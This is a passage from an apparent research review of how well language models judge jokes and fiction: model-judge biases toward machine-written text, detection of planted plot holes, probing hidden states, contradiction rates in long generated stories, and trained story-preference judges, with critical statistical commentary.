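Three models are too few to establish such a pattern. There are six ways to order three judges, so an exact reversal of the writing order would occur by chance one time in six. The pattern also depends on the statistic. Sakabe and colleagues report Pearson correlations too, which use the ratings instead of their ranks, and on that measure GPT-4.1 and Gemini tie at 0.24.

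The table gives clearer evidence that the models overrate machine-written jokes. GPT-4.1 and Claude rated all three models' answers above the top human ones, which people had preferred by a wide margin. Gemini rated its own answers about as highly as the top human ones.

Sakabe and colleagues call this self-preference, but the models did not especially favour their own work. GPT-4.1 rated Gemini's answers slightly above its own, and Claude rated its own answers last of the three. Gemini rated its own answers highest, 0.14 points above GPT-4.1's, but people rated them 0.18 points above GPT-4.1's. The bias seems to be toward machine-written text in general, and how far it extends to fiction is a separate question. Clarity may be one cause, since the models gave machine-written answers almost full marks for clarity and relevance, while people gave them between 2.4 and 2.8.

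### How funny people find newer model-written jokes

People have rated model-written jokes more favourably in other studies, though much depends on which human jokes they are compared with. Axios reports that nearly 70 per cent of participants in a 2024 study from the University of Southern California found ChatGPT's jokes funnier than human ones, which came from crowd workers. In *The Roast of GPT4o* (Lemmens, Genette and colleagues, 2026), participants rated professionally performed insults from Comedy Central's celebrity roasts and insults from GPT-4o without knowing which were which, and the ratings did not differ significantly. But participants read the insults rather than hearing them delivered, which probably helped GPT-4o.

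In *HumorSkills*, Kim and Chilton asked students to rate humorous captions for Instagram pictures. The students belonged to Generation Z and liked this kind of humour. For each picture, they rated the five most popular human captions, five by GPT-4o and five by a system built from OpenAI models. The system describes the picture, generates social conflicts that resemble it and writes 30 captions, from which a version of GPT-4o trained on this audience's humour picks five. Students rated the system's captions 0.21 points above plain GPT-4o's on a five-point scale, and almost level with the human captions. Because the system both writes and chooses captions differently from plain GPT-4o, the comparison can't show how much the trained model's judgement contributed to the higher ratings.

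Kim and Chilton describe a 2025 study by Winters and Van der Stockt in which comedians selected jokes written by GPT-4 and performed them at live improvised comedy shows. Audiences liked these jokes almost as much as the comedians' own. The result therefore shows what GPT-4 can produce when skilled people choose among its jokes.

*SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test, a contest in which thirty-seven teams submitted systems that wrote jokes in English, Spanish or Chinese, or captions for short animations. To discourage systems from reciting existing jokes, the contest required each joke to use an unusual pair of words or respond to a recent headline. People then chose between jokes from two systems at a time. The organisers' own entry, Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, tied for first place in every part of the contest. This ranking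 included no human-written entries, so it doesn't show how the winners compare with human writers.

*lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* describes the system that ranked first in English and Chinese. It generated 50 candidates per prompt with Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, then chose among them with a program trained on people's preferences. The team argues that choosing a joke is now harder than writing one. When the team simply asked a language model which of two jokes was better, the model agreed with people on 41, 32 and 37 per cent of pairs in three collections. Guessing should score 50 per cent. The team does not explain the shortfall, but it may have counted unusable answers as errors.

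Their trained program agreed with people on 77 per cent of pairs from the collection it had learned from, but on only 61 per cent from each of the other two. The contest's raters were also a new audience, which may be why the elaborate process only tied with a simple prompt.

### What a leaderboard judged by models can show

*HumorRank* uses LLM judges instead of people. Nine models wrote jokes for 300 headlines from the same contest and for 400 other prompts. Llama 3.3 70B compared every pair of jokes written for the same prompt, 25,200 pairs in all, and Qwen 2.5 72B repeated the comparisons. The judges had to name what made the winning joke work and what was wrong with the losing one. A statistical model then turned wins and losses into ratings, as in chess:

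> probability that model i beats model j = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

On the headlines, GPT-5 came first with a rating of 1,308, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came third with 1,115. That difference means Llama would pick GPT-5's joke over Gemini's about 75 per cent of the time.

A judge can be unreliable about single jokes and still rank models correctly. Suppose it picks the funnier model's joke only 55 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. Over 300 comparisons, the funnier model will win a majority about 96 per cent of the time. In a small example from the Oogiri study, all three judges were poor at rating individual answers, but each judge's average ratings put the three writers in the same order as people's did.

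Averaging does not remove a bias that affects every comparison. *HumorRank* first tried using competing models as judges and rejected four of them. The table compares each rejected model's win rate when it judged its own contests with its win rate when Llama was the judge.

| Model | Wins when judging its own jokes | Wins with Llama as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 62.6% |
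| GPT OSS 120B | about 75% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | about 57.5% | 45.0% |

The first column is based on only five or ten headlines. Even so, Gemini does seem to prefer its own jokes, while GPT-5's high score may only reflect jokes that other judges like too. Llama did not favour its own jokes, ranking them eighth of nine.

As judges, Llama and Qwen ranked the nine models almost identically (Kendall's tau = 0.889), agreeing on the order of 34 of the 36 pairs. The ranking therefore does not depend on one judge's quirks, but people might still disagree with it because models can share biases, as Fettach and colleagues found in the models they tested.

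*HumorRank* therefore compares Llama's choices with people's. Three people chose the funnier joke in 90 pairs, and the study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.42 among the three people and between 0.43 and 0.46 between Llama and each of them. Taken at face value, Llama agrees with a person about as much as another person does.

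These figures may be too generous to people and models alike. Alpha equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. The researchers recorded each choice as the name of the winning model. If nine names come up equally often, chance disagreement is 8/9, or 0.89. But each rater chooses between only two jokes, so two people tossing coins would disagree half the time:

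> alpha = 1 − 0.50 / 0.89 = 0.44

Unless the researchers corrected for this, an alpha of 0.44 could mean no agreement at all. We could tell from the raw percentage of pairs on which Llama and each person agreed.

*Does Bigger Mean Funnier?* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) compared how a model and people judged jokes on 50 themes, written by five Qwen3 models with between 8 and 235 billion parameters. The model judge ranked the five exactly by size, while people found no significant difference overall. However, when the analysis included only themes on which people agreed with one another, the largest model ranked first. The model judge may therefore have greatly exaggerated a real difference. The length of a joke and which joke came first also influenced the model judge much more than they influenced people.

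*HumorRank* may exaggerate differences too. Llama's ratings put GPT-5 far ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the contest's headlines. In the contest, where people judged, a system that drew on GPT-5 and two Claude models only tied with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller relative of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompts and versions differ somewhat, so the comparison is rough. *HumorRank* also includes a model built by the same researchers, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for comedy, which Llama placed fourth on the headlines and third on the other prompts. *HumorGen* (2026), which presents that model, again used Llama as judge, and two versions of the model ranked fourth and fifth of 15. It would be an important result if people also found the small model's jokes funnier than those of the much larger models it outscored, and a vote like the contest's could test that.

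## Can models find contradictions in a story, including one they wrote?

Contradictions in a story give clearer results than jokes do if researchers know where the contradictions are, and the surest way to know is to insert them deliberately.

### How to plant a plot hole

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, planted contradictions in old short stories, mostly fairy tales, myths and legends. In one of them, a traveller called Michael Hart stops at a house where some girls give him a meal. They then go out, and he never sees them again. Later, two men carry in a corpse, make him roast it on a spit and throw him out because he can't tell them a story. The procedure has five steps:

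1. GPT-4o divides the story into three acts.
2. GPT-4o lists the facts that the first act establishes and scores how much the later acts depend on each. The procedure keeps only facts of middling importance, because changing a trivial fact would alter nothing later on and changing a central one would wreck the story. In Hart's tale, it chose the fact that the girls leave for good.
3. GPT-4-turbo rewrites the story as if that fact were false. The girls now stay nearby while Hart turns the spit, and follow him out with worried faces.
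4. The procedure joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, so the girls leave for good and then reappear.
5. GPT-4o looks at the changed lines five times, and the story survives only if GPT-4o sees a contradiction at least four times. People then check what is left.

FlawedFictions contains 207 flawed stories and 207 unaltered ones, averaging about 730 words. The fifth step removes any contradiction that GPT-4o can't identify even when shown the lines, which may make the test slightly easier for GPT-4o and similar models. People accepted about 70 per cent of the roughly 300 stories they checked.

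### What people and models found

Models get one score for both their verdict on a story and the contradictory sentences they quote. They get full marks for correctly saying that a story has no contradiction, or for saying that it has one and quoting at least one correct sentence from each side of it. Nine students of English took the same test on 50 of the stories, and each story got three answers.

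Since half the stories are sound, the published scores also imply how often each reader passed a sound story, and how often the students located an error:

> combined score = ½ × (share of sound stories passed + share of planted errors located)

| Reader | Sound stories passed | Planted errors noticed | Planted errors located | Correct verdicts | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 88% | 64% | 48% | 76% | 0.68 |
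| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69% | 83% | 64% | 76% | 0.67 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 59% | 87% | 72% | 73% | 0.66 |
| o1, medium reasoning | 98% | 42% | 32% | 70% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 83% | 45% | 33% | 64% | 0.58 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 69% | 57% | 25% | 63% | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | 73% | 34% | 57% | 0.38 |
| Always "no contradiction" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 |

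The top four combined scores are almost equal, but they come from very different behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more of the planted errors, but also flagged more sound stories as flawed, than the students did. OpenAI's o1 hardly ever flagged a sound story but missed most of the errors. Asking models to identify the sentences also matters, because when o3-mini correctly labelled a story as flawed, it pointed to the wrong sentences more than half the time.

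The students usually made mistakes because they overlooked a detail. The models more often misread the story, for example by treating a character's bluff as a contradiction, miscounting the survivors or objecting to magic in a fairy tale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it a contradiction when a character said they wouldn't try on any suit more than once and then tried on several suits.

Some of the errors that models reported in unaltered stories were real. Ahuja and colleagues asked people to check these reports, and the checkers accepted 8 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 37 and 4 of o3-mini's 17. The researchers dropped the stories with accepted errors from the scoring.

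The unaltered stories are old and widely available, so a model might judge one sound because it has memorized the text. Ahuja and colleagues therefore tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two other kinds of sound story. Using the complete rewritten versions from step 3 made little difference. The models did much worse when the researchers instead used flawed stories that GPT-4o had tried to repair by adding a passage to explain the contradiction. The models may have detected the contradiction but ignored the explanation, or the explanations, which nobody checked, may have failed to resolve it.

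### Longer stories and longer reasoning

A second set of 200 fairy tales averages 2,700 words per story. On these longer stories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 76 to 56 per cent and o1's from 70 to 61. Always answering "no contradiction" would score 51 per cent. Much of Claude's decline came from reporting contradictions in stories that had none. It correctly judged 69 per cent of the consistent short stories, but its published scores imply that it did so for only about 36 per cent of the consistent long ones. No people took the long test, so it can't show whether length reduces models' accuracy more than people's.

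One reason for the decline may be that longer stories contain more pairs of sentences that a model could wrongly judge contradictory. A story of 50 sentences contains 1,225 pairs, and a story of 200 contains 19,900.

More reasoning mostly didn't help models find contradictions. Raising o1's reasoning effort from low to high lowered its share of correct verdicts from 71 to 69 per cent. The same change raised o3-mini's share from 55 to 63 per cent, but its combined score fell from 0.52 to 0.47 because it flagged more stories without becoming good at locating the errors. Its reasoning grew from under 1,000 tokens to more than 5,000, several times the length of the story. Ahuja and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often settled on a wrong guess and kept arguing for it.

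Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, as reasoning raised its correct verdicts from 66 to 73 per cent and its combined score from 0.55 to 0.66. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did slightly better, with about a tenth as many tokens.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which uses FlawedFictions to train models, still cites the original scores for Qwen2.5-32B and o3-mini. Without results for the leading models of 2026, we can't assume that the weaknesses in the table persist. A different test gives some reason to expect improvement. In *When Stories Evolve* (2026), a panel of three LLM judges looked for contradictions in stories that models had written about simulated worlds. To report a contradiction, a judge had to name the earlier fact and the conflicting claim, explain why both couldn't be true, and show that no event in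 between explained the change. The panel's majority verdicts agreed with human labels 85.7 per cent of the time on 120 stories. The texts and procedure differ from those of FlawedFictions, so the results aren't directly comparable.

### Plot holes in summaries and retellings

Ahuja and colleagues also used their best detector to look for contradictions that models had introduced. Several models summarised 200 fairy tales in about 1,000 words each and retold the 207 shorter stories in a modern setting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then searched the results, and a second copy checked each contradiction it reported.

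| Text | Originals flagged | Lowest rate for a model | Highest rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 31% | 45% (GPT-4o) | – |
| Modern retellings | 14% | 27% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 53% (GPT-4o-mini) |

In one tale, a dragon's brothers wake him partway through a year-long sleep, and he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon is asleep and then chasing the prince. Retellings went wrong when they moved a talking horse from a fairy tale, where it needs no comment, to a modern city and no character was surprised.

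An automated detector produced all of these rates, and its false alarms affect the comparison. In the test with planted errors, it flagged about 15 per cent of short stories that had no error and 30 per cent of long ones. Those figures are almost the same as its rates for the originals in the table, so most of the "plot holes" in the originals are probably false alarms. The summaries are much shorter than the tales, so they should have set off fewer false alarms. The real increase from tale to summary may therefore be larger than the measured one, from 31 to 45 per cent.

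The detector also misses errors. It noticed 63 per cent of those planted in short stories. If it performs equally well on the retellings, and p is the share that really contain a contradiction, then:

> share flagged = 0.63 × p + 0.15 × (1 − p)

This gives a real rate of about 25 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, compared with the original 27 per cent, and about 79 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, compared with the original 53 per cent. These are rough estimates, because a model's accidental contradictions may be easier or harder to spot than planted ones.

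### What a model registers and what it reports

A model that fails to report a contradiction may not have detected it, or may have detected it without using that information in its answer. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities using 25 pairs of stories. Eighteen pairs came from psychologists' experiments on reading, and the researchers wrote the other seven with Claude's help.

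The two stories in a pair have the same beginning, ending and target sentence, and differ only in a passage before the target sentence. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger in the target sentence. The earlier passage mentions that she is a vegetarian in the incoherent version, and contains nothing that conflicts with her order in the coherent version. In another pair, Tim puts on old faded jeans, which conflicts with his plans only if he is going to a formal restaurant. A model can't tell the versions apart by the target sentence alone, because it is the same in both.

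Six open models rated each story's coherence from 1 to 7. The researchers asked for each rating in 30 slightly different ways and averaged the answers. They also used a probe to examine the models' internal states.

A language model processes text in layers. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which the next layer uses. A probe is a small separate program that tries to read one property of the text from this list. It multiplies each number h by a weight w, adds up the results and gives its verdict according to the total:

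> score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b
>
> verdict = "incoherent" if the score is above zero, otherwise "coherent"

The researchers fit the weights and the constant b to stories whose labels they know, then test the probe on other stories. De Langis and colleagues kept both versions of a story in the same group, so they never trained the probe on one version and tested it on the other.

| Model | Rating of coherent stories | Rating of incoherent stories | Probe accuracy at the target sentence | Probe accuracy at the story's end |
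|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.26 | 6.03 | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.47 | 4.61 | 94% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.63 | 6.61 | 80% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.21 | 5.53 | 96% | 82% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 6.17 | 5.97 | 85% | 60% |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 6.17 | 5.00 | 84% | 63% |

Qwen2.5 7B gave the two kinds of story almost identical ratings, yet a probe of its hidden states could tell them apart 80 per cent of the time. Asking the models a true-or-false question about whether a story was coherent didn't help. The reasoning models sometimes reported problems that weren't there. Qwen3 8B, for instance, called it odd that a character exercised before and after his walks.

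The ratings are hard to judge because De Langis and colleagues had human reading times for the original stories but no human ratings on the same scale. A person might reasonably give 5 or 6 to a story with one odd sentence. One of the three basic wordings also asked the model to rate the story's "quality" on a scale from poor to high coherence, which may have made the answers less clear. But neither point explains why Qwen2.5 7B hardly distinguished the two versions.

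### What a probe can and cannot establish

A successful probe shows that a model's hidden states contain information that separates the two kinds of story. It doesn't show what that information is about or whether the model uses it.

De Langis and colleagues point out that the probe may be detecting surprise rather than incoherence. All six models gave the target sentence a lower probability in the incoherent story, as a program trained to predict text should when a vegetarian orders a cheeseburger. But many unexpected events don't contradict anything, and good stories depend on them. The study didn't include stories with surprising but consistent events, which would show whether the probe detects incoherence or only surprise.

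The probe also had an easier task than the model. The researchers trained it on labelled examples and specified which sentence to examine, while the model had to find the problem in a whole story. With only 50 stories, each one counts for two percentage points.

Researchers could test whether a model uses the information by altering its hidden states along the direction the probe found and checking whether its ratings change. De Langis and colleagues report no such experiment.

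The models may lose track of the contradiction before they answer, since the probes became less accurate by the end of the story. Llama 3.1 70B fits this explanation because it had a strong probe at the end and its ratings separated the stories most clearly. The other models fit it less well. Qwen2.5 72B had an equally strong probe at the end but separated the stories much less clearly, while Qwen3 8B had one of the weakest probes at the end but separated them better than every model except Llama 3.1 70B. The models may also still be able to look up the information at the target sentence without copying it to the last word.

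In the study, models were also more sensitive to events that don't suit a setting, such as Tim's jeans, than to actions that don't suit a character, such as Mary's order. The probes were generally more accurate on the first kind. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is, supports this finding less than it seems to. For Llama 3.1 70B, incoherence raised average perplexity from 16 to 31 in setting stories and from 6 to 12 in character stories. The first increase is larger in absolute terms, but perplexity roughly doubled in both cases.

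### Contradictions in the models' own long stories

It is easy to keep track of facts in short stories by other people. In *Lost in Stories*, Li and colleagues gave models 2,000 prompts to write stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Each prompt gave the model a bare idea, an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and ending to connect.

No team could read that many long stories closely, so o4-mini did the checking. It first pulls out passages that might conflict, using a separate list of things to look for in each of the five categories of error. It then compares the passages in pairs and decides which really contradict each other. For each contradiction, it records where the two passages occur and why they clash. Longer stories offer more chances for error, so the main measure is a density:

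> error density = contradictions found ÷ (words in the story ÷ 10,000)

The table gives the results for some of the models, including the two commonest categories of error.

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Facts and details | Timeline and plot logic | Average length in words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
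| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 6,237 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 3,724 | 0.15 |
| Grok 4 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 2,765 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.45 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. Most models made more errors when writing from a bare idea than when they had an opening or outline to follow.

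The original fact usually appeared in the first quarter of the story, and the contradiction came between a third and halfway through. The gap was widest for geography and dates, at about 30 per cent of the story, or 2,700 words in a story of 9,000. It was much smaller for switches of narrator, such as from "I" to "he". The checker, o4-mini, also supplied these positions, so if it misses more errors at the end of a long story than in the middle, errors will seem to cluster in the middle.

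Li and colleagues also measured entropy in two small Qwen3 models. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. In the passages with errors, it was 12 per cent higher than in the stories as a whole for one model and 19 per cent higher for the other. They conclude that a model "does not err unknowingly". That goes too far, because entropy can also be high when a model has many suitable names or dates to choose from, and those are the kinds of detail that stories contradict. Still, a program could use high entropy to choose which passages to check first.

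### How far to trust the checker's count

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had another model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate contradictions. The checker found 55 per cent of them, and 88 per cent of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found about 14 per cent on average. Li and colleagues conclude that the checker is better than experts, but the novelists earned one dollar a story and finished all 200 within two days. At eight hours a day, they had less than five minutes for each story, so the comparison is weak evidence about careful readers.

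If the checker did equally well on the main stories, the real error density would be 1.6 times the published one (0.88/0.55). GPT-5's would rise from 0.11 to about 0.18. The models' ranking would stay the same unless some models make subtler errors than others. GPT-5's remaining errors could well be the kind that o4-mini misses.

False alarms could make the count too high. In the test, the checker made 72 incorrect reports in 200 stories, or 0.36 per story, which is almost as many as all the errors it reported per story for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the 72 may have been real contradictions that nobody planted, and GPT-5's low total shows that the checker doesn't raise false alarms at this rate everywhere. But 88 per cent of its reports were correct when every story contained five errors, and its reports will be less reliable when most stories contain none.

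*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) supports this concern. Its human readers checked 36 stories that the same kind of automated judge had marked. They agreed with four of the errors the judge reported, rejected four and found one it had missed. Human readers also miss errors, so their count is imperfect too. Large differences in the table, such as the one between GPT-5 and MiniMax-M1, should hold despite these errors. The differences between Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2 are too small to rank those models.

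### Checking each scene before writing the next

A writer can avoid many of these errors by keeping notes. In *ConWriter*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a program that makes a language model do this without further training. It writes one scene at a time and keeps two sets of notes. The first holds what should stay fixed, such as the premise, the rules of the world and the characters' attributes. The second records what has changed, including events, relationships, dates and unresolved threads.

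Before each scene, the program lists what must already be true, what must happen in the scene and what must not. In the story about Ilse, the program's notes would record that she sold her only car in March, and the list for a scene in August would rule out her driving it. If a draft has her driving to work, the program prompts the model to rewrite that sentence, then checks the scene again. The program updates its notes only after a scene passes. It also applies the entropy finding by checking scenes more closely when the model's word predictions were uncertain.

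Li, Yang and colleagues tested three models on 20 of the *Lost in Stories* prompts, with minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words. The table shows errors per 10,000 words, first for the model alone and then with ConWriter. o4-mini again counted the errors.

| Model | 3,000 words | 6,000 words | 12,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17 → 0.04 | 0.41 → 0.07 | 0.33 → 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.07 → 0.13 | 0.64 → 0.30 | 0.66 → 0.33 |
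| GPT-5.4-nano | 0 → 0 | 0.25 → 0.05 | 0.08 → 0.03 |

The reductions look large, but some rest on very few errors. At 3,000 words, the paper credits ConWriter with reducing Qwen3.5-Plus's errors by 79 per cent. All of the model's errors, with and without ConWriter, were in the five stories that continue a given opening, where the average density was 0.6629 without ConWriter and 0.1407 with it. A single error in one of five stories would produce these averages if the faulty story had the following length:

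> without ConWriter: 10,000 ÷ (5 × 0.6629) = 3,017 words
>
> with ConWriter: 10,000 ÷ (5 × 0.1407) = 14,215 words

The published averages are consistent with both lengths but not with a second error in either set, so the checker found one contradiction in each set of 20 stories. The density fell because the second faulty story was almost five times as long as the first.

The gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is more convincing. By the same arithmetic, its errors fell from roughly ten to one at 3,000 words, and from about 16 to 8 at 12,000. Removing either the notes on changing events or the check of each scene raised its error density at 3,000 words from 0.13 to about 0.7.

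Because of the extra checking, ConWriter used, on a sample of five prompts, about three times as many tokens per story as Qwen3.5-Plus alone, eight times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 13 times as many as GPT-5.4-nano. It also failed to finish the longer stories reliably with GPT-5. After repeated corrections, GPT-5 sometimes left the error in place, or fixed it but made the story shorter than required.

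### Has anyone had a model audit its own story?

ConWriter comes closest to testing whether a model can find contradictions in its own story. It uses no specially trained checker, so the model that writes the scenes also seems to do much of the checking. But the paper doesn't report how many contradictions these checks caught, how many they missed or how often they flagged a scene that had none. The final count of contradictions fell, which shows that the procedure as a whole helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but not how much of the improvement came from the model noticing its errors rather than from keeping notes and writing in small steps.

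None of the other studies measures how well a model finds contradictions in its own fiction. *The Generative AI Paradox* asked GPT-4 questions about a story it had written, but didn't ask it to search for contradictions. Ahuja and colleagues used the same detector to check every model's summaries and retellings, and Li and colleagues used o4-mini to check every model's long stories.

Testing whether models overlook contradictions in their own stories would require long stories by several models and careful human readers with time to list the contradictions. Each model would then search its own stories and the other models' stories in a fresh session, without being told which were its own. If it missed a larger share of its own contradictions than of equally serious ones by other models, it would be worse at checking its own work, whereas equal shares would indicate a general problem. Human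 writers would have to search their own drafts as well, because people also overlook mistakes in their own writing.

### A consistent plot can still be unprepared

Suppose the last paragraph of a country-house mystery reveals that the gardener is the murderer, and nothing earlier points to him or rules him out. The ending isn't a continuity error, because it contradicts nothing in the story, but a reader is likely to feel cheated because nothing supports it. Writers call such an ending a deus ex machina. The checker in *Lost in Stories* looks for major outcomes without any earlier cause, but a detective story also needs clues that point to its ending.

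In *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2026) measure whether a mystery plays fair, meaning that its clues mislead a careless reader but would let a careful one find the culprit. They prove that a single way of reading can't produce both effects, because clues that steadily lead a reader to the truth can't also lead the same reader away from it. The story therefore has to work on two readings, one before the solution and one looking back.

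The researchers had 14 models, or versions of models, each write ten 25-paragraph mysteries, one paragraph at a time. They compared two simulated readers. The gullible reader is o3-mini, instructed to take events at face value and name a culprit after each paragraph. The "know-it-all" reader is the model that wrote the story. From several points in the story, the researchers had it write 5 to 20 continuations and noted which character it most often made the murderer.

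> fair play = know-it-all reader's accuracy − gullible reader's accuracy

A story fails if this difference is less than one paragraph's worth, or 0.04. Six of the ten stories by Llama 3.3 70B failed, as did four of GPT-4o's. Newer and larger models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, didn't reliably write fairer mysteries than older and smaller ones. In one story by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the know-it-all reader gained no advantage before the solution, which means the text up to that point hadn't made the model's ending any more likely than the alternatives.

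Twenty people also read some of these stories, along with stories by Agatha Christie and Arthur Conan Doyle, and guessed the culprit after each paragraph. Using their accuracy in place of the know-it-all reader's gave average fair-play scores of 0.33 for Christie, 0.13 for the models and 0.07 for Conan Doyle. The measure classed three of the six Sherlock Holmes stories as having a deus ex machina, but it suits Holmes stories badly because they are often more about how the crime happened than who did it. The scores also correlated only weakly (0.25) with readers' own ratings of fairness. A low score therefore suggests an unprepared ending but doesn't prove it.

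The method of writing also put the models at a disadvantage. Those that reason before answering lost their reasoning after every paragraph, so they couldn't choose a murderer at the start and remember the choice without revealing it in the story, as Christie could. A model that chooses the culprit only when it has to write the solution can't plant clues in advance, however well it understands clues. Letting the models keep private notes, as ConWriter does, would show how much of the failure comes from forgetting the plan and how much from not knowing how to prepare an ending.

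## Can models tell which of two stories is better?

A story can be free of contradictions, plant its clues fairly and still be dull. When neither of two stories contains an error, researchers can only compare a model's preference with readers' preferences. Those readers may be professional writers, students or strangers voting online, and a model can agree with one group much more often than with another.

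### Fourteen questions from professional writers

For *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues asked eight people who write or teach writing how they would measure creativity in fiction, and condensed their 126 suggestions into 14 yes-or-no questions for judging a story. The questions include whether the ending feels earned, whether the story avoids clichés and whether it has a meaning beneath the surface.

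Ten other experts then applied the questions to 48 stories. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 had each written 12 of nearly the same length from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. Three experts read each story without knowing who had written it. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7 per cent of the questions, Claude's 30.0, GPT-4's 27.9 and GPT-3.5's 8.7. The experts agreed only moderately on individual questions, with a kappa of 0.41 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but their total scores for each story correlated at 0.69.

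The same three models also answered the questions as judges. Their average kappa with the majority of experts was 0.02 for GPT-3.5, 0.04 for GPT-4 and −0.01 for Claude. For comparison, imagine a judge that passes every *New Yorker* story on every question and fails every machine-written one. Going by the published pass rates, it would give the same answer as an expert 79.5 per cent of the time, when chance would give 56.1:

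> kappa = (0.795 − 0.561) / (1 − 0.561) = 0.53

So a judge that could only recognise the professional stories would easily have beaten all three models. The models may have detected the difference but been too lenient, because a judge that answers yes to nearly everything also gets a kappa of about zero.

These models are long out of date, but the reason for wanting an automatic judge has not changed. Having an expert assess one story took about half an hour and cost $20.

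### Learning from votes on Reddit

Reader votes cost less to collect than expert judgments. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses votes from a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt. The researchers paired stories written for the same prompt whose votes differed by at least 25 per cent. The story with more votes had to be the one posted later, so that its lead did not come from having more time to collect them. The winner was also longer in 65 per cent of pairs, so they removed pairs until length did not predict the result. This left 2,480 test pairs of stories, all posted since 2023 and averaging 550 words.

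Without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the winning story 73 per cent of the time, DeepSeek-R1 71 per cent, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3 about 70 per cent each, and Llama 3.1 8B 58 per cent. Verdicts were right more often when the model's explanation discussed the plot.

Fein and colleagues then trained small models on 43,827 older pairs. In the most accurate version, the model gives each story a score r, and training reduces this quantity:

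> loss = −log σ(r of the winner − r of the loser)

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the first story wins. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the winner's score is 2 higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way reached 78 per cent.

Another kind of trained judge, which names the better story directly, did almost as well, but its accuracy fell to 72 per cent when it had to write out its reasoning first. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), by contrast, reports that trained judges that reasoned were about 30 per cent more accurate than those that only produced a score. It tested them on 1,800 pairs matched for length, grammar and factual accuracy.

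The two studies measured different preferences. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), the labels in *Beyond Correctness* come from 11 professional evaluators, who spent eight hours learning a rubric and then scored machine-written texts for creativity, style and emotional resonance. Reasoning may help a judge apply criteria like these but do little to help it predict what Reddit users will like.

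Fein and colleagues also tested whether their trained judge worked on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the judge picked the best and worst of each set. Crowd workers preferred the story the judge ranked highest 57 per cent of the time and the one it ranked lowest 41 per cent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. The best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart, so 57 per cent is low. Either the stories for each prompt were much alike, or the qualities that win votes for people's stories do little to distinguish good machine-written stories from bad ones.

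### Untrained judges and newer stories

Two studies from 2026 tested untrained judges on stories by more recent models. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) took 100 human-written stories from the same Reddit forum and had five models write 20 each: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. Llama 3.3 70B and 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing who had written each one. The table gives average ratings for five of the qualities.

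| Quality | People rating human stories | People rating machine stories | Llama rating human stories | Llama rating machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
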